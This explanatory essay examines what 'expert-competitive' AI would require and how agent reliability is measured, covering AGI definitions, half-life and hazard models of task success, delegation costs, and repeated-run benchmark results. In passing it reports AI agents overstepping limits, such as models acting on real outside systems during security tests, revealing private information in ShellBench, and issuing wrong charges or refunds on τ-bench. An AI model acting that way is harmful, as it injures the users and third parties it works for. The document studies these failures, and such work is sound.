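# Expert-Competitive AI: What It Would Take to Do Expert Work Unaided, and How to Test for It

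## What it would mean for an AI system to compete with experts

Expert-competitive AI refers to AI systems that could do the work of a qualified professional, such as an accountant, an engineer or a research scientist, without that professional's help. Today's systems already assist with much of this work. A model drafts a contract clause or finds a fault in a program, and a person then decides whether the result is good enough. Researchers and companies disagree about how far this kind of help is from work that a client or a journal could accept without changes. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "expert" can mean anyone from a newly qualified practitioner to the best specialist alive.

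An AI system can answer a tax question correctly and still omit something the client needs to know. *DAYJOB* (2026), a collection of test assignments for AI systems from the data company Surge AI, includes the case of Anna, who plans to sell her condo. She moved out in August 2024 and asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under the usual US rules, a seller can exclude up to $250,000 of gain if she lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna meets this requirement on both dates. But once she has been away for more than three years, she will no longer have lived there for two of the previous five, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale slips past the end of August 2027. An AI agent answered her question about the two dates correctly but didn't mention this risk, which she hadn't asked about.

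An assistant does part of this job. Anna's adviser might ask a chatbot to state the residence rule or turn rough notes into a letter, but the adviser would already have read the file and would read every line of the letter before sending it. An agent does more of the job. It is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as files, code and a browser. Starting from Anna's email and a folder of her records, an agent would look up the purchase date, work out the tax under each closing date and write the letter. The letter is the deliverable, the finished product of the task. The agent also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Even a model that knows the tax code is not much use if its scaffold cannot open a scanned receipt.

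A professional still has to catch the August deadline if the agent missed it, and someone has to sign the advice. Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that this remaining work is becoming the core of professional skill. They say the practitioner guides the system, verifies and vouches for its output, and answers for what goes wrong, and that no algorithm can automate this role. But their argument combines checking with responsibility, which are better kept separate. Checking and repairing a letter is labour, and a trial can show whether a system still needs it. Responsibility for the letter is a legal and professional position, which a senior partner holds even when a junior colleague has done the whole job without a mistake. A person could therefore remain responsible for the letter even if the system made checking unnecessary.

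### The working definition

"Expert-competitive" has no standard definition. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, places the term between AI at average human level and full artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the chapter, an expert-competitive system would do "independent economically valuable work, real knowledge creation, technical work you can count on", with an occasional dumb mistake. It would also have "significant but limited autonomy", which leaves open how much a person may help before the work stops being the system's own.

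Under a stricter working definition, a system is expert-competitive in a line of work if it can do a qualified professional's work without a person steering or repairing it, with results accepted about as often as the professional's own. An intervention is any correction, hint or decision that a person supplies between setting the task and receiving the deliverable, and it counts against the system. A supervisor's suggestion to take another look at 2027 is an intervention, but a fact that every adviser would have to get from Anna is not. The system's results don't have to be accepted every time, because clients and reviewers send back the work of good professionals too.

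The first requirement on the essay's list is independence, which includes finding the relevant information and acting on it, as well as working for a long time without a break. The assignments in DAYJOB come with a median of 30 files and a maximum of 123, and part of the work is finding out which ones matter. One client, an industrial silo-services company, assumes that it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log in its files shows crews working in five states, which affects where it owes tax. An independent adviser finds the log, understands what it means and corrects the client.

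Ambiguity is harder, since the system sometimes needs to stop and ask. In another of Surge AI's cases, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts. An agent told them that they were not legally married and based its advice on that unverified assumption, when it would have been better to ask. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that a general AI system needs, and even the fully autonomous system they describe can tell when to consult people. But an agent shouldn't ask about everything, because that would leave the user to do the work.

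Research consists of creating knowledge, which is only a small part of most tax advice. Creating knowledge requires results that are new, true, supported and worth having, and a result can easily have some of these qualities but lack others. A theorem can be new and correct but interest nobody, a hypothesis about a disease can be new and exciting but false, and a lucky guess that is correct gives other researchers nothing to build on until someone supplies the support.

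Evolutionary computation, a branch of computing in which programs breed and select candidate solutions, offers a precedent for judging such results. The field has held an annual contest for "human-competitive" results since 2004. An entry must meet at least one of the eight criteria in SIGEVO's *Humies Awards* rules. *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* has a shorter list of four, and one way to qualify is with a result that would count today as a patentable new invention. The principle behind the criteria, according to *Definition of "Human-Competitive"*, is that a result must stand on its own merit, with no credit for being produced by a machine or for interesting the researchers who build such machines. This is a sound rule for any claim of machine discovery, but it applies to one result at a time. A single patentable invention doesn't show whether the same system would produce another,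 or how much people contributed to the choice of problem.

The remaining requirement is dependability, which determines how much of a system's work a professional still has to check. The technical term is reliability, which covers how consistently a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, how well it signals when it may be wrong, and how well it avoids serious harm when it fails. Suppose an agent writes ten letters like Anna's and nine are right. If it flags the doubtful one, the partner only has to read that letter. Otherwise the partner has to read all ten, and the firm has bought only a fast drafting tool. So a system can complete its work without help and still need a professional to check everything it produces.

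### Three earlier yardsticks

The best-known rival definition is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like the working definition, it includes autonomy and economic value, but it sets a much higher bar because a system must outperform people, rather than match them, at most of the work in the economy. A system that only equalled good tax advisers and had no other abilities would be expert-competitive in tax but far from AGI. The charter also doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. Morris and colleagues add that requiring economic value seems to imply deployment, and they prefer to ask what a system could do, since legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use.

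OpenAI has come to use the term more loosely. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, a claim that *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) sets beside the charter's wording. At the same briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler, 2026), and said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. A few months earlier, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had restated the mission to make AGI benefit everyone but did not repeat the definition. Used this way, the term sets no standard that a system could fail to meet.

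"Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, sets pass marks, at least on paper. It rates performance and generality separately. A "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at the 90th and an "Exceptional" one at the 99th. "Skilled" restricts the comparison to people who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with fluent, literate adults. The Expert level is stricter than it sounds when applied to tax advice, because nine in ten people with the skill fall below it, including many advisers whom clients are happy to pay.

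The same framework has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. On this scale, "expert" means that the AI drives the interaction while a person gives guidance and feedback or does some of the subtasks. The working definition rules out that help. Only the top level, "agent", is fully autonomous, though in ordinary use the word is looser and many agents work under close supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the framework's treatment of generality as either "narrow" or "general", and propose five levels of generality instead. Some such gradation is necessary for professional work, because a profession is broader than one task and much narrower than all of cognition.

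The December 2024 proposal for "artificial expert intelligence" distinguishes a leading scientist from a merely skilled one by two abilities. The first is combining knowledge in new ways, and the second is critical thinking, defined as separating correct statements from incorrect ones and recognising where knowledge runs out. The proposal adds a method for bounding errors as a system reasons. Of the three yardsticks, it comes closest to treating dependability as part of expertise, whereas the charter leaves dependability implicit. But its definition is about reasoning through novel problems, and much of what makes an adviser independent is more routine, like opening the dispatch log. It also takes the top expert as its standard, which most professionals don't meet.

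### Which expert

All of these definitions compare the system with a person, and the result can depend on which person is chosen. A junior in the first year of practice might well have written the same letter to Anna, without the deadline, so the agent matches that junior. OpenAI's aim of an "automated research intern" sets about the same standard. A median adviser would probably have mentioned the August 2027 deadline, and a leading specialist might have asked why Anna wanted to wait at all. An adviser who uses the same agent, reads its letter and adds a sentence about the deadline does better than the agent whenever that sentence matters.

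Broad measures of machine intelligence compare systems with educated adults in general rather than with experts. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind follow-up to the levels framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample is reasonable for studying memory or attention, but few people in it prepare tax returns for a living. A system could outscore nearly all of them without showing how it compares with professional tax preparers. Burnell and colleagues also warn that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the workflows where people will use it.

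The conditions experts work under matter as much as which experts are chosen. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, discuss a study that compared an AI system with 21 doctors on published diagnostic cases. The doctors were generalists, the cases were unusually hard, and the researchers did not let the doctors use search engines or consult colleagues. Such a comparison measures what doctors can work out without help, which is seldom what patients depend on. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that if drivers normally have modern safety aids, a driver without them is the wrong baseline for judging self-driving cars.

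The comparison also depends on what counts as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model together with its tools, but acknowledge that its apparent intelligence then depends on the scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This is a problem for a theory of intelligence, but it hardly matters to an employer, who gets the model and the scaffold together. The comparison should also include price. AI Impacts, a research group, lists a system's price range among the questions that any definition of "human-level" leaves open.

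An expert who also uses AI is the hardest comparison for an AI system to beat, and often the most informative. If that expert does no better than the system alone, the expert adds nothing to the work. Monperrus, a software researcher, asks where people are still "AI-competitive", meaning at least as good as the best available AI. He thinks that being "human-competitive" is now a minimum standard for most digital tasks. The working definition compares the system with a qualified professional, neither a beginner nor a star. A fair comparison gives that person whatever tools are normal in the job, so the standard rises as AI tools become normal.

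### Tasks and jobs

A task has a beginning and a deliverable, and usually someone has already decided that it is worth doing. A job is a long series of tasks, plus the work of noticing which one comes next, remembering what the client said in spring and fixing last year's mistake. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which maps benchmark scores onto levels of human expertise, cautions that a model at "Domain Expert level" on a benchmark cannot necessarily replace domain experts in their work. The model has still matched or exceeded the accuracy of real experts on the benchmark's closed questions, under limited time.

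A bar exam is a fair guide to a human candidate partly because people who can pass it tend to have other abilities it does not test, such as reading a long file carefully or noticing that a client is confused. A model that passes may not have those abilities. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* points out that passing the bar exam or the medical boards offers few guarantees of expert-level performance.

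Tests built on realistic deliverables get closer to the job, but graders mark each deliverable against a rubric, a list of criteria that may be incomplete. In DAYJOB, an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, which cover the calculations, the supporting evidence, the consequential issues and the finished document. Anna's deadline can be on such a list only if an expert thought to write it down. Autor (2024), in *Expertise, Artificial Intelligence, and the Work of the Future*, defines expertise as the domain-specific knowledge or competency that a particular goal requires, and recalls the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Autor concludes that older computers could not take over tasks that their programmers did not explicitly understand. Systems that learn from examples avoid some of this limitation, but it still applies to people who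 write rubrics, who are likely to leave out whatever experts do well without being able to explain it.

A comparison between an AI system and an expert should still include only the work that is the expert's responsibility. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* expects people to go on setting direction, making trade-offs and deciding what is worth doing. Some of these decisions are part of the professional's job. A researcher chooses which question to pursue, for example, so an expert-competitive research system would have to choose well too. Other decisions belong to the client, such as Anna's decision about whether to sell her condo, whoever advises her.

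## How small error rates add up over long work

Writing a letter like Anna's takes many small steps, such as finding the purchase date, counting the months she lived in the condo, looking up the exclusion and working out the tax. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and any one mistake spoils the letter. The chance of a correct letter after n steps is then p^n. If p is 99%, the chance of success over 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises this only to about 61%. To succeed 95% of the time over 100 steps, the agent needs a p of 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%, which allows roughly one mistake in 2,000 steps.

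This arithmetic supports the pessimistic argument that an AI agent can be good at every part of a job and still be unable to finish it alone. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. An agent that gets all 100 steps right in 99 letters out of 100, and all 100 wrong in the remaining letter, is also right at 99% of steps, but 99% of its letters are sound. Real agents probably fall between these two cases, because one misread date can throw off several later figures.

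The argument also applies only to work that succeeds or fails as a whole. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. An agent that fails 1% of those problems still produces about 990 usable answers. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Errors compound in such work because later steps depend on earlier ones.

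### A half-life for agents

It is hard to say how many steps a real task has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. His starting point was METR's time horizons, which state the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of work, where a minute is what a person would need and not the agent's own running time. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

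S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether someone describes an hour's work as one task or as six tasks of ten minutes.

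The formula also converts a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives t = T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is 0.32 times T50 for 80% success and 0.0145 times T50 for 99%. A 40-hour horizon at 50% success is therefore about 12.9 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. Forty hours is realistic for the best current models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts them at about a working week.

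An agent's 50% horizon is about six doublings longer than its 99% horizon. Ord used the seven-month doubling time METR had found in early 2025 to estimate that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Faisal gives a more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which would shorten the wait to under two years.

### Testing the half-life

If agents have a half-life, METR's 80% horizons should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5, from August 2025, fits less well. METR gives it a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from METR's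 report on the model, a ratio of 0.18. GPT-5 therefore fails more often on short tasks than you would expect from its results on long ones.

Some of this misfit may come from the way METR draws its curves. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that its 80% and 50% figures are not fully independent, because it fits a single two-parameter curve to all the results. An agent that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon. In a separate note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that fixing one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Lowering GPT-5's 50% horizon by 20% and leaving its 80% horizon unchanged would raise its ratio to 0.23. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's older data with different weights and got a slope for GPT-5 that implies a ratio of 0.29, close to the half-life prediction.

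The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, so a small change in success rates could move it a long way.

If the misfit is real, one explanation is that an agent's hazard falls as it works. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival, which adds a shape parameter κ to the half-life model. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, rises over time when κ is higher and falls when it is lower. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 corresponds to a κ of about 0.67, within that range. Hamilton's results persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard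 Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all, mainly because every model Hamilton tested had a κ below 1.

But the same curve can appear when every task has a constant hazard, as long as some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is just under four hours and its 80% horizon is about 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The riskier tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, and the safer ones for almost all the successes at long lengths, so the overall hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours also point to a mixture, since the model always succeeds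 on about a third of them, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

Zhao proves that a horizon curve as flat as METR's curve for GPT-5 could come from a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on how the tasks differ. Running the same task twice gives more information. With a constant hazard, two attempts at a two-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a four-hour task, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If the hazard falls within a task, the second half of the long task is safer than the first, so the long attempt should be more likely to succeed than both short attempts together.

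On METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this comparison clearly showed a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older release, it suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depends on the source of the human times, and it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. The test also assumes that separate attempts are independent and that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that carries on. The results would look the same if longer tasks were harder per minute. There is therefore fairly good evidence against a single half-life for each agent, but only weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

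This uncertainty matters most at high success rates. The table below starts from a 40-hour horizon at 50% success and compares the half-life curve with Hamilton's Weibull curve and the log-logistic curve that METR uses, both adjusted to match GPT-5's ratio of 0.18.

| Success rate | Half-life | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 7.3 hours | 7.3 hours |
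| 90% | 6.1 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

The two adjusted curves agree at 50% and 80% by construction, but at 99% they already differ by a factor of two. The curves that Hamilton fitted to the full data differ more, by a factor of 20 according to Ord, who calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

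### Errors that an agent repairs

A programmer who makes a typing mistake usually sees the program fail and fixes it, but the pessimistic argument assumes that every error is final. Suppose an agent catches and repairs a share d of its errors before they do any damage. Its hazard falls to (1 − d) times the original value, and its 50% horizon grows from T50 to T50/(1 − d). If d is 0.9, the horizon is ten times as long at every success rate. The agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 400-hour one, and its 99% horizon under the half-life model would grow from 35 minutes to almost six hours. In the 100-step example, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of success rises from 37% to 90%.

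The agent still makes just as many mistakes as before. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the horizon again, so modest progress in checking can have large effects on long work. An agent that repairs a steady 90% of its errors has a constant hazard, just like an agent that repairs none, but the hazard is lower. The shape of the curve therefore cannot show how much the agent repairs. For this reason, it doesn't quite follow from the good fit of the half-life model that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, as Ord inferred.

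People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant half-life predicts. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts about 0.4%. Ord's paper mistakenly gives 6.25%, which understates the gap. Hamilton estimates κ at 0.37 for people and suggests that they are better at correcting errors. That may well be true, but the human data combine people of different ability, and mixing people can flatten a curve just as mixing tasks can.

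How large d can be depends on the work. An agent can repair a formula in a spreadsheet, but it can't take back an email or easily undo a filed tax return. To fix a mistake, it also needs some sign that something is wrong. A program crash is a clear sign, but if Anna's letter left out the August 2027 deadline, nothing in it would look wrong.

A second agent could read the letter, but it might miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get through and the horizon is 100 times as long. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% get through and the horizon is only ten times as long, the same as with one checker. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warns against multiplying their reliabilities. A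 checker that works differently, such as a program that recalculates the tax, is likely to add more than another copy of the same model.

An agent that detects a problem it can't repair can stop and ask for help, which Pan and colleagues count as reliable behaviour. That seems right for safety, but any fix a person supplies is still an intervention.

### Limiting the error at each step

The December 2024 proposal for artificial expert intelligence aims to control errors before they accumulate. It applies an idea from learning theory, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), to reasoning. A PAC method comes with a guarantee that its error will stay below a chosen limit with at least a chosen probability. In the proposal, the system breaks a hard problem into smaller ones and controls the precision of each part as it works, instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

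This could work because the chance that at least one step fails can never exceed the sum of the chances for the individual steps, whether or not the failures are independent. To keep the chance of failure over 100 steps to at most 5%, a system can therefore allow each step a 0.05% chance. This is the same 99.95% success rate per step as before, but it no longer requires failures to be independent. The system can also allot more of the 5% to steps that are hard to check and less to the easy ones.

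It is hard to show that a step meets its limit. With testing alone, it takes about 6,000 trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that a step fails less than 0.05% of the time. The trials must also resemble the case at hand, which is least likely for the novel problems the proposal is meant for. An exact check avoids much of this work. For example, a calculator can confirm a sum, and a proof-checking program can confirm a step in a formal proof.

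The guarantee also assumes that the list of steps is right. Anna's letter could omit the August deadline even if every step passed its check, because no step involved asking what would happen if the sale was delayed. These error bounds are therefore most useful for work that divides cleanly into parts with dependable checks.

### When delegation pays

An agent doesn't have to be expert-competitive to be useful, as long as a person can check its work cheaply. Let H be the cost of having a person do a task, A the cost of running the AI, C the cost of checking the result and q the agent's success rate. Suppose for now that the check catches every failure and that the person then does the task from scratch. Delegating costs A + C every time, plus H in the share (1 − q) of cases where the agent fails. This is cheaper than H when

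q × H > A + C

In words, delegation pays when the success rate times the cost of doing the work exceeds the cost of the AI plus checking.

If a person's time costs $100 an hour, a three-hour research task costs $300 (H) to do by hand. If the AI costs $10 and checking its work takes half an hour, or $50, delegation pays when the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents there complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. At that rate, delegation saves $78 per task on average, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. On complex inference coding, where Udinmwen reports a 75% failure rate, it would save only $15 at the same prices.

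The longer the work takes to check, the more often the agent has to succeed for delegation to save time. If checking takes two hours, perhaps because the person has to repeat most of the analysis, the agent has to succeed 70% of the time. If checking takes as long as the task, delegation never saves time. The formula slightly underestimates the benefit of delegating, since a failed attempt can still contain something useful and save part of the three hours.

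Missed errors change the answer much more. Suppose the check misses one faulty result in ten, and each missed error costs the firm a loss L of $10,000. With m for the share of failures that the check misses, the condition becomes

q × H > A + C + (1 − q) × m × (L − H)

The new term subtracts H because nobody redoes the work when an error goes unnoticed. At a success rate of 46%, the term comes to about $524 per task, which turns the average saving of $78 into a loss of $446. The agent would now have to succeed 81% of the time, instead of 20%, for delegation to pay. If the person working alone would also make a $10,000 error in 2% of tasks, the required success rate falls to about 70%.

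The firm could also stop checking. It would save $50 per task, but every failure would cost it $10,000. With these figures, dropping the check is cheaper only when the agent succeeds more than about 99.4% of the time, whether or not the calculation includes the person's own mistakes. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon reaches that success rate only on tasks of up to about 20 minutes. To do the three-hour task unchecked, it would need a horizon of roughly 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

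## Tests that repeat the same task many times

Suppose an agent gets 75% of a firm's letters right. It might get the same 75% right every time and always fail on the rest, or it might have an independent 75% chance of success on every attempt at every letter. If the firm ran each letter eight times, the agent would get 75% of the letters right on all eight attempts in the first case, and about 10% (0.75^8) in the second.

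A test that runs each task once gives both agents the same score, but the firm could use them very differently. If an agent always fails on the same kind of letter, staff can learn to handle those letters themselves. If it fails at random, somebody has to read every letter, including the kinds it got right last week.

All-runs success, written pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all k attempts. A related measure, pass@k, is the share it completes correctly in at least one of the k attempts. At eight attempts, both measures are 75% for the agent with the fixed pattern. For the gamble, pass^k is 10% and pass@k is 99.998%. A wide gap between the two measures means that an agent's results depend heavily on luck.

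### Four dimensions of reliability

The most detailed framework for measuring reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University first released in February 2026. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and scores each from 0 to 1.

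Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. Its main component is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Scores from only five runs also tend to be slightly too high, because an agent with an unreliable success rate can get the same result five times by chance. If an agent had a 75% chance of success on every task, its average score would be 0.40 with five runs per task but 0.25 in the long run. The full consistency score is the average of outcome consistency, the similarity of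 the agent's actions between runs, and the steadiness of its costs and running time.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

The team averages this ratio over three kinds of change: faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions.

To measure predictability, the team asks the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. With c for the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure,

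predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

This score combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent that reports 75% confidence in every letter and gets 75% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which letters to check.

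Safety here has a narrow meaning, which is limiting the harm done when things go wrong:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98 on safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the other three dimensions. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

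### Reliability as accuracy rose

The team ran every task five times on each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from March 2024 to May 2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 466 questions that require web browsing, files or several steps of reasoning, and the team used the 165 in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Where possible, they turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's answers. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load.

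Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores 15 agents on both. The least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate gets 80.0% right and scores 0.85. Across all 15 agents, the two measures have a correlation of about 0.92. But about four-fifths of the difference in reliability between the least and most accurate agents comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.81, while consistency and robustness each rise by only 0.05.

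Some of this gain in predictability follows automatically from higher accuracy. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so its score could rise with its accuracy from 0.17 to 0.80 even if it got no better at recognizing when it was wrong. The most accurate agent scored 0.81, which is barely higher than 0.80 and lower than the 0.84 it would have scored by reporting 80% confidence every time.

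Robustness had little room to improve, since even the least accurate agent scored 0.92. The nearly flat trend in overall reliability therefore partly reflects how the team built the score, and outcome consistency is more informative. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87 on outcome consistency, and the other eleven between 0.55 and 0.80. The agent that scored 0.80 is only 16.7% accurate, so its consistency comes mostly from repeated failure. These figures use a corrected formula. The original gave zero to any task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

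Progress also depended on the kind of work. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84, apparently for GAIA and τ-bench respectively. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structure makes consistent behaviour easier, since a customer-service agent has a limited set of actions while a web search can go in many directions. Most models coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. This is surprising because a new phrasing seems a smaller disturbance than a broken tool.

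The newest models broke the fewest rules on τ-bench, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. But a model can complete a task correctly and still act unsafely. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on everyday jobs such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Of the attempts that met every criterion for correctness, 9.9% still failed a safety criterion, for example by revealing private information. Pan and colleagues recount that several companies' models also acted on real outside systems during security tests in 2026.

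### All-runs success on newer models

Results are similar for professional work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models eight times on each of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 24.0% of single attempts and completed 13.4% of the tasks in all eight runs. If it had had a 24% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have completed only about 1 task in 90,000 in all eight runs. Most of its successes therefore came from tasks it could do fairly reliably.

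Single-attempt scores have since risen substantially. Mercor (2026), the company behind the benchmark, reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on a revised version, and its *APEX newsletter* page lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. These scores don't show how often the models would succeed on eight out of eight attempts at the same task.

Other benchmarks from the second half of 2026 do report repeated runs on recent models. They cover everyday tasks (*ShellBench*), business workflows (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026), programming in a game engine (*OpenGameEval*, 2026), and audits (*FinancialAuditBench*, 2026). The table lists some of their results beside the older one from APEX-Agents.

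| Work tested | Model | Attempts (k) | One attempt | At least one of k | All k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, consulting and law | Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| Everyday tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Game programming | Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 65.5% | 80.4% | 48.8% |
| Business workflows | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| Financial audits | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
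| Financial audits | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 76% | 13% |

In four of these rows, a recent model succeeds about two times in three on a single attempt but succeeds on every attempt for fewer than half the tasks. Much of the drop comes in the first few attempts. On the audits, Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 69% on one attempt to 54% when it must succeed on all three, and then only to 44% when it must succeed on all eight. It therefore gets a large share of the audits right nearly every time, while its results on others vary from run to run.

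Models with nearly the same average success rate can differ widely in consistency. On the business workflows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeds 59.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%, but over 20 attempts, Sonnet's all-runs success is 25.4% and Astra's is 46.9%. A firm that compared only averages would slightly prefer Sonnet, the much less consistent model. Any benchmark that saves only one run per task has the same problem. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks were completed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 were completed every time.

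There is also strong evidence that the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is already small for the best models on some structured work. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests long chains of dependent requests to other software. Leading models' success rates fall by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they must succeed on all five attempts instead of one, while the rate for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, falls by 26.3 points.

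But a small gap can also mean that a model fails consistently. Across 48 of the data-analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gets everything right in all three attempts on 35% and in at least one attempt on 42%. On the other 58%, it never gets everything right.

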